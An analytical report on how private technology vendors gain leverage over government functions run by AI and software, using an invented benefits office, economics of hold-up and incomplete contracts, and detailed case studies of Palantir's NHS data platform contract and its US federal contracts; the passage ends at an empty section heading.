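# Private technology vendors as control points in AI-run government administration

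## How a supplier can gain control over part of a government function

Much of public administration consists of repeated decisions under rules, such as who receives a benefit or which patient gets the next operating slot. Governments have long bought computers to keep records of this work, and they now also buy software and AI models that do part of it. Private companies usually own, run and update these products. England's health service, for instance, runs a national data platform on software from the US company Palantir. A company in that position may hold a control point, which is a place in a system that lets its holder stop, change or steer what the system does.

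A government can give up a control point without deciding to. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early warning systems, describes a shift in public bodies from building AI tools to buying them, under procurement rules originally written for goods and basic services. Some tools aren't covered even by those rules, because public bodies acquire them through small purchases, subscriptions or donations that trigger no review.

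### A benefits office that runs on software

In an invented example, a regional office pays rent support to 200,000 households. A claimant fills in a web form and uploads a payslip and a tenancy agreement. A language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) extracts the income and rent from the documents, and a rules engine applies the regulations to those figures. The model then checks the claim for signs of fraud and drafts the decision letter, and the payment goes out overnight. Officials see only the claims that the software sets aside. Ten years ago 400 caseworkers did this work. Now 30 remain, and they mostly answer complaints. Rent support in this office is an executed function, meaning a state task that software carries out rather than only advises on.

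The office signed one contract, with a consultancy that acts as prime contractor, meaning it brings in the other suppliers. Others besides the consultancy also have control over the system.

| Layer | Who holds it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting: running the software and the model on particular computers | A cloud company | Stop the service |
| Data platform: the store of claimants' records and the links between them | A software company | Restrict access to the records, or make them hard to move |
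| Rules and workflows | The consultancy, on the ministry's instructions | Settle how a regulation becomes a test, and how soon a new law takes effect |
| Model weights: the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model behaves | An AI developer | Refuse to hand over a copy, so that nobody else can run the model |
| Model replacement: delivery of a newly trained version in place of the old one | The same AI developer | Change how the system treats every claim |
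| Usage policy: the vendor's contractual rules on what customers may do with the product | The same AI developer | Forbid a use, such as fraud checks, and suspend the account |
| Knowledge of how it all fits together | The consultancy's engineers | Repair faults, and name a price for each change |

The ministry writes the regulations and pays the bill.

The row on rules matters more than it may seem, because regulations leave gaps that an engineer has to fill. For example, they may leave open whether a student loan counts as income in the month it arrives or across the whole term. The engineer's choice becomes policy for every student who claims. *Fairness Theatre* uses Frank Pasquale's phrase "black box governance" to describe private companies making policy through design choices.

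Having an official sign off the difficult cases protects a ministry's control less than it may seem to. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists six things a state must control to keep its authority over an AI-supported decision: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks move between models and reviewers, which version runs, what the system refuses to do, the logs, and final approval. An official who approves each case controls only the final approval, and the supplier may already have settled the available options. The paper is a conceptual argument about armed forces and contains no experiment, but its list applies almost unchanged to a benefits office.

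### Dependence, leverage and authority

People who worry about vendors tend to run four different things together.

The benefits office *depends* on its suppliers if it cannot pay claims without them. Dependence alone does not give a supplier *leverage*, which is the ability to obtain a concession by making or threatening a change in supply that the other side cannot easily avoid. The office also depends on the electricity company, for example, but the company cannot single it out for a higher price if a regulator sets the tariff. A vendor *uses leverage* when it makes a demand and the customer gives way. *Formal legal authority* is the right in law to decide, which the ministry keeps throughout the example. *Counter-leverage* is whatever the state can do to the vendor in return through contract, law, regulation or withdrawal of business.

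Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, shows how much authority over a system can differ from practical control of it. The health policy newsroom KFF Health News counted 25 states that had given the consultancy Deloitte contracts for the systems that determine who is eligible. Those states had 53 million enrollees in April 2023, and the contracts were worth at least $5 billion. In WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, Deloitte executive Kenneth Smith says that the states own the technology and that agencies "direct" its operation.

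In 2025 Congress tied Medicaid for many adults to having a job, so states had to have their systems recoded. Company estimates for five states totaled at least $45.6 million, according to KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*. Kentucky approved its first changes on an "emergency" basis. The states clearly depend on their contractors, and this is also fair evidence that the contractors have leverage. Senator Ron Wyden used the word "leverage" for the contractors' position in a report by WUSF (2025), a Florida public broadcaster, on a Senate inquiry into them. Vermont's experience is stronger evidence than his remark. The contractor Optum had pledged a discount on a module for the new work rules, but the state could not use the discount because the module would have meant "moving to a new system when we don't have to".

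Nobody has shown that the companies used their leverage to overcharge. Accenture's estimate for Iowa rose from at most $7 million in March 2025 to about $20.3 million in July, but the first figure covered only work checks under a state plan, while the second also covered the federal law's other Medicaid provisions. The federal government pays 90% of what states spend on developing these systems, so states have less reason to haggle than their total bills suggest.

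A Dutch dispute over ordinary software is a clear example of a supplier using its control. Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs Dutch tunnels, locks and bridges, had relied on VMware's products for more than fifteen years, ITdaily reported. Broadcom bought VMware at the end of 2023 and replaced permanent licences with subscriptions. The agency's cost would have risen from €2.1 million to €4 million a year, according to the trade site Techzine, and when it chose to leave instead, Broadcom refused to support the old software past July 2025 while the agency moved off it. A judge in preliminary proceedings ordered Broadcom to provide up to two years of support, with a penalty of €250,000 a day, capped at €25 million. The state's counter-leverage worked because the court acted before the support ran out, but it only gave the agency time to leave and did not restore the old terms.

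A usage policy also gives the vendor some authority, in the form of a contractual right to withhold service for certain uses. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic as a conflict over whether a company may do so for uses that the state considers lawful.

### When nobody can do the work by hand

If the model in the benefits office only advised, a caseworker would read its summary, check the payslip and decide the claim. If the AI developer suspended the account, claims would slow down and caseworkers would go back to reading payslips themselves. The developer would have little leverage, because the office could make up for the lost help with some overtime.

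With 30 people left, the same suspension stops rent payments within days, because recruiting caseworkers takes months and the people who knew the old procedure have gone. The contract and the model may be identical in the two cases, but the office is now more dependent on them. An assessor should therefore ask early on whether a system advises or executes, and should check the answer against staff numbers, since an office can still describe a system as advisory long after the last person who could disagree with its advice has left.

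Expertise tends to move from the government to the supplier. Matt Salo, who used to head the association of state Medicaid directors, told KFF Health News that the companies have the expertise and are "kind of running circles around the state capacity".

The caseworkers could also refuse. An official who thinks an instruction is unlawful can query it, delay it or go to a union, and it is hard to instruct 400 officials quietly. But a new threshold in a rules engine applies to every claim the same night. This gives more power to whoever controls the rules layer, which will often be the minister rather than the vendor. The vendor gains power when it makes the change itself, or when nobody in the ministry can tell that it has.

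### The hold-up problem

Economists analyzed this kind of situation long before governments bought AI. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press that party A installs and rents to publisher B for $5,500 a day. A spends $1,500 a day running the press, and the purchase price works out to $4,000 a day, so A breaks even. The press would be worth $1,000 a day elsewhere. A second publisher, C, would pay at most $3,500 a day to use it where it is.

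Before A bought the press, B had to offer $5,500 or go without. Now B can offer only $3,600, and A does better to accept than to turn to C. A can lose up to $2,000, the difference between the agreed rent and C's offer. Klein and colleagues call this amount an appropriable quasi rent, meaning income that A needed to justify the investment but that B can take once A has made it. In this situation, known as the hold-up problem, one side makes an investment that is worth much less with any other partner, and the other side then reopens the terms.

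The supplier can also squeeze the customer, which is the case that matters here. A newspaper with no other press at hand loses its edition if A pulls out, so A can allege breakdowns and demand more than $5,500. The threat is credible even where carrying it out would be illegal, because the damage starts at once and litigation takes time. The paper's footnotes include evidence for this: newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not, because a book can wait for another printer. Rent support is more like a newspaper, since it can't easily wait for another supplier.

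A supplier can gain this control without a monopoly, even though a ministry may have had ten bidders for the original contract. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), explains how that competition narrows through asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value when its owner moves it to another use or user. The benefits office makes such investments when it converts its records to one platform's format and has its regulations coded in one vendor's tools. Others build up unplanned during the contract. By the fifth year, the consultancy's engineers know why the code treats certain odd cases as it does, and no rival bidder does. At renewal, the government is then negotiating with only one or two suppliers. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a British study of AI in the public sector, local officials describe a similar position, with very few specialist suppliers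 and councils "at the mercy of vendors" when they want a product changed.

Holding a competition at the start does not ensure good service throughout the contract. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009), a post on an economics blog, describes a hypothetical company with a 30-year contract to run a water system. The company lets the pipes decay towards the end if it doubts that it will win renewal, and can let the service slip if it is sure that it will.

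Klein and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to this argument, which is that a supplier that exploits one customer loses future business from others. A company that sells to forty agencies has a lot to lose by exploiting another. I expect this to restrain most vendors in most years. But the restraint can end when a vendor's strategy changes, and in the Dutch case a change of owner was enough to end it.

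### What a contract cannot specify

A better contract can only partly limit a supplier's control. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains that every such contract is incomplete because nobody can foresee every case. It therefore matters who holds the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

In their model a provider can put effort $e$ into cutting costs and effort $i$ into improving quality, and the contract can pin down neither. Cost cutting saves $c(e)$ but lowers quality by $b(e)$. Society would want it to continue only until

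$$c'(e) - b'(e) = 1,$$

that is, until one more unit of effort brings back just one unit of saving after the damage to quality. A private owner needs no permission to cut costs and keeps the whole saving, so it carries on until $c'(e) = 1$. That is too far, because $b$ has dropped out of the sum. For a quality improvement, by contrast, the owner must negotiate a higher price with the government and keeps only half the gain, so it does too little. Public employees have weaker incentives still on both counts, since they need approval for everything and the government can replace them. Private provision therefore usually comes out cheaper, with quality that may be better or worse.

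Hart and colleagues still favour private firms for refuse collection, where cost cutting does little harm, and for weapons, where the buyer can specify what the product must do. They would keep foreign policy in-house, because a government that changed its mind about a country would have to buy the change from a contractor it could not easily replace. A benefits office falls somewhere in between. Its rules are far easier to write down than a foreign policy, but legislatures keep changing them, and the government may then have to buy each change from its existing contractor, as the Medicaid bills show.

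### Why an AI model leaves more open

With ordinary software, an auditor who can obtain the code can in principle find the line that refuses a claim when savings exceed a limit, and so settle a dispute about what the software does. Fixing a fault can still be slow. KFF Health News reports that faults in Deloitte-run systems can take months to correct.

The model that reads the payslips has no such line. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right on many examples. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will treat a handwritten payslip from a cleaner with three employers, so the only way to find out is to test it. If a contract demands 98% accuracy on a set of test claims, a model can satisfy it whether its errors are spread evenly across all claimants or fall mostly on cleaners.

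Model replacement makes this worse. If the developer substitutes a version that is cheaper to run and passes the same test, the loss in quality is the $b(e)$ that the private owner leaves out of its calculation. The office may learn of the loss through complaints. It also starts without independent knowledge of what it bought. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), which draws on interviews with vendors and officials and on 39 completed disclosure forms, notes that governments rely largely on information from vendors when they decide to adopt an AI system.

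Wei and Shu describe five ways a supplier can shape decisions without formal authority. It can build restrictions into the model or the terms, change the version, or withdraw or reprice access. It may be the only party able to explain why the system refused something. More slowly, officials can get used to what the product does well and start to want only that. All five can happen without bad intent.

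*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), however, argues that firms can change AI infrastructure suppliers more easily than application software, because several developers offer comparable models and the firm's own code remains portable. That seems right for the technical connection to a model. A ministry that owned its rules and records could connect them to another model fairly quickly, but it would then have to test the new model's behaviour on its claims from scratch. In the benefits office, the data platform's supplier and the consultancy probably have more control than the AI company.

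### The questions for an assessor

The order matters, because each answer narrows the next question.

1. Which layers does the vendor hold, directly or through subcontractors, and does it hold the same layers in other agencies?
2. Who can switch the system off, and how long could the office keep working without it?
3. Who can change the model, with how much notice, and can the office refuse the new version or go back to the old one?
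4. Which uses do the vendor's terms forbid, and who decides whether a given use is one of them?
5. What would it cost to leave, in money and in interrupted service?
6. Which of these powers could a contract return to the state, and would the state have the staff to exercise them?
7. If the vendor used everything it holds at once, what could the state do in return, and would that take effect before the payments stopped?

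## Finding out what the vendor holds: Palantir in England's NHS

The Federated Data Platform (FDP) gathers hospitals' operational records, such as waiting lists, theatre bookings and bed occupancy, and presents them to staff through shared applications. NHS England, the public body that runs England's health service, bought the platform in November 2023 from a consortium led by the data analytics company Palantir. The platform runs on Foundry, Palantir's commercial product. NHS England has published much of the contract, and the statistics regulator has examined claims about the platform's results, so outsiders can check what Palantir holds more closely than they usually can with a vendor.

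### From a pandemic data store to a national contract

Palantir's role in the NHS grew out of the Covid-19 Data Store, a collection of health data for the pandemic response that the company helped to run in 2020. Tech Monitor reported that NHS England released details of Palantir's contract only hours before the campaign group Foxglove was ready to take legal action to get them. According to the health journalist Joe Talora, pilots of two hospital applications began in 2021, one for planning discharges and one for coordinating planned operations.

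The tender for a permanent platform opened in January 2023. That June, before choosing a winner, NHS England gave Palantir a twelve-month, £25 million contract to move critical pandemic products from Foundry to the winning supplier's platform (NHS England, *Palantir Foundry Transition & Exit Contract*, 2023). Palantir later won the tender, and the new platform was also Foundry.

Services already in use depended on the outcome of the purchase. Dunn's *Federated Data Platform Programme* (2025), an assessment by the health department's most senior official for spending, records that Foundry already handled Covid and flu vaccinations and stocks of protective equipment. It adds that the NHS could not have kept extending the two hospital pilots without the purchase. By the time the contract was awarded, 26 trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals) had piloted a version.

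None of this proves that the competition was unfair, and NHS England says that many assessors scored the bids against set criteria. But rivals had to describe what Palantir could already demonstrate in working hospitals. Williamson's account of competition narrowing during a contract applies here too, though much of the narrowing happened before the main contract began. The government's chief commercial officer had noticed the pattern elsewhere. Palantir built a system, free of charge, for housing Ukrainian refugees, then won two contracts to run it, worth £10 million. He wrote to the company about free offers that serve "to gain a commercial foothold".

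### How the platform works

Every organisation on the platform has its own instance, called a tenant, with its own data and access rules. NHS England has a central tenant, and each trust and integrated care board (a regional body that plans local services) can have its own.

Records reach a tenant through connectors, which are programs that draw data from the hospital's existing systems, such as those for patient administration and staff rosters. One hospital's booking system might store "TH3 AM" and another's "Theatre 3, session 1", with the surgeon's rota in a separate table at both. The platform maps all of this to a single kind of object, a theatre slot, and links it to a patient, a surgeon and a bed. A shared dictionary called the canonical data model defines these objects, and the linked set of objects in a tenant is its ontology. Under the services schedule in NHS England's *FDP Services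 Agreement*, Palantir is responsible for developing and maintaining the dictionary and for keeping the ontologies it deploys consistent across local tenants.

This middle layer matters most to an assessor. A developer can write an application once, in terms of "theatre slots", and any trust can use it. This also makes the platform hard to replace, because every application refers to the platform's objects instead of the hospital's own tables.

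A second company, IQVIA, supplies privacy technology that sits where data enters the platform and where it moves between organisations.

The contract requires an approval step before data first enters a tenant and before tenants share it. Within those approved flows, software copies, cleans and links the records. Most of what follows is display. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) describes the main applications:

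- The inpatient and outpatient tools apply agreed criteria to the waiting list and flag entries that may no longer belong there, such as duplicates. Hospital staff decide whether to remove them.
- The theatres module finds under-used sessions and shows which patients are most urgent. Staff book the slots.
- OPTICA, the discharge tool from the first pilots, tracks inpatients and the tasks that still stand between them and going home.
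- The referral-to-treatment tool lists patients for staff to check against national waiting-time rules, and Cancer 360 does something similar for cancer patients.

In hospitals, the FDP mostly advises rather than executes. That could change under the existing contract, which lists core capabilities beyond those of the current tools, including selecting groups of patients by rule and passing them to other applications, inviting people for vaccination, and ordering nationally procured medicines. Even flagging has some influence, because a manager with thousands of entries on a waiting list will look first at the ones the software has marked. Whoever sets the criteria therefore partly decides which patients get a second look.

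### Who holds each layer

| Layer | Who holds it | What the NHS would keep if Palantir left |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Trusts and NHS England | The records in hospitals' own systems, plus copies of platform data |
| Hosting | Amazon Web Services, working under Palantir | Nothing, since hosting comes with the subscription |
| Foundry | Palantir | Nothing |
| Canonical data model | NHS England owns it, Palantir maintains it | The definitions and their documentation |
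| Connectors and commissioned applications | NHS England, by its own account | The rights, and designs to rebuild from |
| Know-how | Palantir's engineers and a growing number of NHS staff | Whatever its own staff have learned |

Data protection law distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who acts on the controller's instructions. In its processing instructions for the national ontology, NHS England (2025) names itself as controller, Palantir as processor and Amazon Web Services as the subcontractor that hosts the system. The equivalent document for the National Data Integration Tenant, another national instance, also lists IQVIA and Microsoft (NHS England, 2025). These labels determine who may lawfully decide, but not who is technically able to act, which matters more when assessing a vendor's leverage.

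Palantir's staff can see identifiable patient data where their work requires it. The main text of NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023) forbids the supplier to identify, access or use NHS data "other than in the course of Service provision". It also bars attempts to re-identify patients unless NHS England requests this. Palantir needs written consent before another company may process personal data on its behalf, and staff outside the UK may not access personal data. These terms limit why and where staff may use the data, so an engineer repairing a fault in a patient list may still read the list. The National Data Guardian, an independent statutory adviser on health data, issued a statement in response to public concern about access to patient information in the national tenant.

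This access may be the most important fact about the contract for privacy, but it gives Palantir much less leverage. The company could hardly threaten to misuse records without risking prosecution and the loss of its other public customers. Withholding records would not work well either, because hospitals' own systems remain the primary clinical record. Palantir must also supply NHS data on request in a format that NHS England reasonably specifies, and deliver back-ups at least every six months.

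### Does the NHS own any of the software?

Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, has claimed that the contract leaves the NHS with no software and no rights, which is true of Foundry but not of much of what surrounds it.

The software schedule of NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* lists "None" under software that the supplier licenses to the NHS, and it lists no third-party software. It lists Foundry separately as a cloud subscription that lasts "For the Term". The NHS therefore never receives a copy that it could run on its own computers, and its right to use Palantir's copy ends with the contract.

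NHS England's *Contract explainer* says that the NHS owns the intellectual property in whatever it commissions, including the canonical data model and the products its own staff build. The contract's wording is consistent with that. Under one clause, NHS England licenses "Project Specific IPRs" to Palantir for the length of the contract, which would make little sense unless NHS England held them.

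It is harder to say how much these rights are worth without Foundry. An application that NHS staff wrote with Foundry's tools belongs to the NHS, but it reads Foundry's objects and runs in Foundry's environment. With a new supplier, the NHS could reuse the definitions, the criteria for flagging a patient and the screen designs, but programmers would have to rebuild and retest much of the working software. The contract allowed for this kind of work, "migrating, rewriting" and refactoring, even for products that came from the earlier platform. The explainer is therefore fair about ownership, but Wrigley's complaint is still close to the truth about what would run once the subscription ended.

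### What Palantir can change during the contract

A supplier that runs software on its own servers can change it without visiting the customer. The contract requires three months' notice before a new release or upgrade, but exempts updates to the cloud service. Foundry is a cloud service, so its updates don't require that notice.

Palantir can also revise the standard terms on which the NHS uses Foundry. It doesn't need NHS England's consent if it gives three months' notice, applies the same standard terms to all its customers for the product, and leaves each side's liabilities and the balance of risk materially unchanged. NHS England may object within six weeks if it reasonably expects serious harm from the change, and the parties then have three weeks to settle the matter. If they don't, the clause's remedy is for NHS England to terminate the whole agreement immediately without paying compensation,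 which protects a customer well only if it can leave within weeks.

Two other provisions would matter if Palantir deliberately put pressure on NHS England. Palantir has a month to report a change in its ownership, so NHS England might learn of a takeover like Broadcom's purchase of VMware only after it had happened. And if Palantir deliberately abandoned the service, the cap on its liability for most losses would rise from 150% to 200% of a base amount that NHS England has blacked out. A determined supplier could treat such a cap as the price of leaving. NHS England also points to step-in rights, which let it take control of the service in an extreme event, but it would still need someone who could run Foundry.

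### Who knows how it works

The contract lets each side keep using the techniques and know-how it gains, as long as it discloses no confidential information. Palantir's engineers can therefore use what they learn about hospital scheduling in their work for other customers. In return, the company must write the documentation that a future competitor would need, and make it good enough for NHS England "and any other third party supplier" to create products and change the data model.

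NHS England says that its own staff operate, develop and maintain the platform's core services, and that NHS staff manage many of the national products. OPTICA partly supports this. A trust in the north-east of England devised it with an NHS support unit that the contract also lists as one of Palantir's subcontractors, so some of the consortium's knowledge is held within the NHS.

An assessor can test whether the documentation has transferred knowledge from Palantir by checking fault logs for who repaired the last twenty serious faults, and change records for who last altered the canonical data model. If they were mostly Palantir staff, the transfer hasn't happened yet.

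### The price and the blacked-out pages

Most reports give the contract's value as £330 million over seven years. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract* (2024) put expected first-year spending at £25.6 million at least, with the total depending on more trusts joining. Tech Monitor reported a value of £480 million on the day of the award.

NHS England has committed to only three of the seven years. The initial term runs to March 2027, and extensions of two years, one year and one year could take the contract to March 2031. A contract notice that values only the committed period will therefore show a smaller sum than the headline figure, and both can be correct. The agreement ends unless NHS England gives at least 90 days' notice that it wants to continue. This wording favours the customer more than newspaper references to a "break clause" in early 2027 imply.

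NHS England has redacted the prices, the liability caps, the inventory of older products and the whole schedule in which Palantir describes its technical solution. The pricing stays confidential until five years after the contract ends, which could mean until 2036. Legislators may overlook that the confidentiality clause expressly allows NHS England to disclose Palantir's confidential information to Parliament and its committees, with a similar exception for examinations by the national auditor. A committee can therefore ask for the solution schedule, and NHS England could not cite the confidentiality clause as a reason to refuse.

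### Live trusts and dependent trusts

NHS England reported that 170 trusts had signed up to the FDP by the end of May 2026 and that 139 were "live". But a health department official cited by the London Review of Books said that 52 of those 139 used no FDP applications, a figure repeated in The Week's *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*. That leaves 87 trusts, or 63% of the live ones, using at least one.

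The 52 rest on one unnamed official, at second hand, but NHS England's own counts for each product make the figure plausible:

| Application | Trusts realising benefits, end of March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inpatients, theatres module | 39 |
| Inpatients, waiting-list module | 37 |
| Referral-to-treatment validation | 27 |
| OPTICA | 25 |
| Outpatients | 16 |
| Cancer 360 | 2 (5 trusts use it) |

No application in the table reaches a third of the live trusts. NHS England also says that 137 trusts report benefits, which seems to contradict the official's figure of 52. NHS England probably includes tools for analysts and for submitting data returns, so a hospital that sends its statistics through the platform can count as benefiting even if no nurse or theatre manager opens it.

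Cambridge University Hospitals' *NHS Federated Data Platform* shows that the trust uses only one application on the platform, OPTICA. If the platform stopped, the trust would lose only its view of complex discharges. It considered the other applications but chose alternatives because these "deliver more benefits to our patients". It did not formally appraise alternatives to OPTICA, on the grounds that national planning rules require every such trust to use the platform and that OPTICA is free to the trust. The rules it cites cover the years from 2026/27, but OPTICA was up for approval by the regional board in September 2024, so the lack of a charge may have mattered more at the time.

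Formal adoption, working dependence and vendor control therefore need separate measurements. Agreements and live tenants measure adoption, but once use is compulsory they mostly measure compliance. The programme's "Green" rating among major government projects, from July 2025, is similar evidence, since it indicates that delivery is on track. To measure dependence, an assessor would have to go to a hospital and ask which tasks would stop without the application, how soon, and whether anyone still has the spreadsheet it replaced. Control comes from the contract and the technology, and it is the same for a trust that uses five applications as for one that uses none, because Palantir can update Foundry for both.

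The trust figures also leave out NHS England's own dependence on Palantir, which may be the heaviest. The central tenant took over national work such as vaccination and equipment stocks. An assessor who looked only at hospital uptake could conclude that Palantir has little leverage and overlook a national service with no substitute ready.

### Whether the tools make a difference

The benefits affect the vendor's leverage as well as value for money. If a hospital would do just as well without a tool, a threat to withdraw it matters only because of the disruption of changing. Dunn's assessment put the expected benefits at about £780 million over seven years. How much hospitals have gained so far is disputed, mainly on grounds of method.

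NHS England claims that trusts with the theatres module had treated 111,589 additional patients by the end of March 2026. NHS England's *Methods for the published uptake and benefits information* explains the calculation. For each trust $i$, analysts take the number of patients treated since adoption, $N_i$, and subtract what the trust would have treated at its old weekly average, $\bar{n}_i$, over the same number of weeks, $w_i$. Then they add up the trusts:

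$$\text{additional patients} = \sum_i \left( N_i - w_i\,\bar{n}_i \right)$$

Suppose a hospital averaged 200 operations a week before the module and 205 after it. After 100 weeks, the hospital contributes 500 additional patients to the total, whether the extra five a week came from the software, a new surgeon or a reopened theatre. The total also keeps growing while the hospital stays above its old average, even if nothing has improved since the first month. The Week reports that Foxglove found nearly a third of the trusts with the module performed fewer procedures after it arrived. The total can still be large and positive because rises at other trusts outweigh these falls. Neither figure shows whether the module helped or did harm, because other changes at the hospitals could have affected the number of procedures.

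Some of the other counts measure activity. The figure of 87,842 patients "safely requested for removal" from inpatient waiting lists counts requests made through the tool, and NHS England has no record of how many patients hospitals removed before they had the tool.

The claim about discharges is the most contested. NHS England compares average delay days (days patients spend in hospital after doctors have declared them fit to leave) in the year before a trust adopted OPTICA with those in the latest year after adoption. They fell by 13.58% for patients who stayed more than 7 days and by 15.25% for those who stayed 21 days or more. The "15% decrease in delayed discharges" in press reports comes from the second figure, which measures days rather than discharges. NHS England dates adoption from three months after a trust goes live and uses the twelve months before adoption as the baseline. Read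 literally, that baseline includes three months of OPTICA use, which would understate any real effect.

The Health Foundation (2026), an independent health charity, compared trusts with and without OPTICA, using public data and a confidential list of participating trusts. The two groups had very similar numbers of delay days and showed no difference in trend. Trusts that adopted OPTICA had been improving gradually beforehand and continued to improve at about the same rate. According to a case study on NHS England's website, delay days for long-stay patients fell by 37% at South Tyneside and Sunderland, but the Health Foundation found a marked deterioration there. The Health Foundation adds in its letter that OPTICA may still be useful to staff in other ways.

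If discharges were already getting faster, a before-and-after comparison will show an improvement even if the tool does nothing. This is the main reason to trust the Health Foundation's design over NHS England's. But the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Health Foundation analysis of the impact of the Optimised Patient Tracking* (2026), the regulator's reply to the charity, notes that the Health Foundation included all patients, while NHS England looked only at stays of more than seven days, which the tool is meant for. An effect on long stays could be hard to see in an average over all patients. NHS England's claim is therefore unproven, but the evidence doesn't quite show that OPTICA fails at its purpose.

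The regulator had already examined how NHS England presented these numbers. Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* (2026), published in July, shows that NHS England added a sentence to its methods page on 6 June admitting that it could not "draw conclusions about cause and effect". Foxglove (2026) had found no such sentence in archived versions from early in the year. Ten days after the change, a health minister told MPs that the platform "is delivering for the NHS" and cited a 14% fall in discharge delays without that caveat. In the same answer, published in UK Parliament's *Palantir* (2026), the minister credited Cancer 360 with a quicker diagnosis for 7% of nearly 94,000 patients. NHS England's figure was a 6.8% average improvement in performance against a diagnosis target, not a share of patients, and only two trusts counted as benefiting from the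 tool.

Press accounts made the regulator sound harsher than it was. It welcomed the new sentence, accepted that NHS statisticians had worked independently, and asked for them to have a stronger role in public statements. NHS England agreed to put the warning on its main page, to state that trusts write their own case studies, and to plan the release of results for each trust. Someone had already requested those results under freedom of information law, and NHS England (2026) had confirmed that it held some of them. On 22 July, NHS England updated the OPTICA claims, keeping the percentages but adding a statement that they do not establish a cause. Less reassuringly, the regulator had announced that the page would describe the simpler figures as "a count of actions taken", but the page calls them "a count of benefits deriving from actions taken".

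Better evidence is coming, but slowly. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, is due to report on the platform's rollout and costs in the winter of 2026–27. Imperial Consultants' *FDP Evaluation Strategy* (2026) sets out an independent evaluation that starts with the theatres module and OPTICA, then adds interviews, national surveys and an assessment of value for money. The evaluation's final report is due in 2029, two years after the contract's first term ends.

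NHS England has told the regulator that controlled comparisons are difficult because trusts adopted the platform on different dates. But the staggered dates also help, because trusts that are still waiting can serve as a comparison group for those that have started. For OPTICA, analysts could get a partial answer before 2029 by repeating the Health Foundation's comparison on longer-stay patients alone. Both NHS England and the Health Foundation used hospitals' regular discharge returns, and NHS England has already separated out the longer stays.

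## Adding up one vendor's position across agencies: Palantir in the US government

NHS England has one main contract with Palantir, but the US government has many, because the company sells much the same software to the armed forces, the tax authority and the departments for veterans, agriculture and homeland security. An auditor could find each contract reasonable and still misjudge the company's overall position. An agency that estimates the cost of leaving Palantir normally assumes that no other agency will leave at the same time. If six agencies wanted to leave in the same year, perhaps because a new owner had raised prices, they would compete for the same few rival suppliers and security-cleared engineers. Their total cost would then be higher than the sum of their separate estimates.

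### The main contracts

Most of the details below come from HigherGov (2025), a commercial database that republishes federal contract records. The Homeland Security entry comes from FPDS (2026), the government's own procurement database. The values are ceilings, the most that agencies may spend.

| Contract | What it covers | Ceiling and length | Form of award | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army enterprise agreement | Palantir's commercial products, for the Army and other defence agencies | $10 billion, July 2025 to July 2035 | Sole source, one bid | HigherGov |
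| Maven Smart System | Military intelligence and command software | $1.275 billion, May 2024 to May 2029 | Sole source, after a prototype | HigherGov |
| Department of Homeland Security purchase agreement | Licences, maintenance and set-up across the department | $1 billion, February 2026 to February 2031 | "Full and open competition", one offer | FPDS |
| Veterans Affairs statistics platform | Analysis to support the department's decisions | $385.4 million, September 2025 to September 2030 | "Full and open competition", four bids | HigherGov |
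| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) data interface | Access to tax data for other software | $14.2 million, one year from September 2025 | "Full and open competition" | HigherGov |

Maven brings intelligence from many sources onto one map, where commanders plan and direct operations. Palantir is its prime software integrator, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users by extrapolating from a growth rate that Palantir claims. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million because it expected a surge in demand, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget. By then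 every regional command used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

Since 2018, IRS criminal investigators have used a Palantir system to search and link financial records. The agency has paid more than $130 million for it, according to The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump's IRS Conduct "Massive-Scale" Data Mining* (2026). Smaller orders cover a "Compliance Hub" for analytic models, worth up to $13.3 million according to HigherGov's records, and fraud detection, worth up to $2.25 million.

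Palantir's health work goes back to at least 2021, when it won awards worth $150 million from Veterans Affairs and the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, according to *Palantir rakes in $150M to integrate the VA’s EHR data* (Becker's Hospital Review). The new statistics platform has a wider purpose than its name implies, since Veterans Affairs asked for a product that could support "full operational decision-making" (Collins, 2025).

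The Homeland Security agreement covers the whole department, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement. By December 2025, Palantir had also started work on a platform for the department's immigration services agency, according to *New contract shows Palantir is working on a tech platform* (Mathews, 2025). Much of the public argument about Palantir concerns immigration enforcement, but the Homeland Security agreement's ceiling is a tenth of the Army agreement's.

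Palantir's work at the Department of Agriculture, which signed a $300 million agreement with the company in 2026, most resembles the invented benefits office. The company's Landmark platform took online applications for a farm aid programme that paid out more than $4.4 billion in its first five days, according to *Palantir Aims to Protect the U.S. Food Supply*, a Barchart article for investors. As in the invented office, the department would depend more on Palantir if county offices lost the staff who handled paper forms.

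### What the figures leave out

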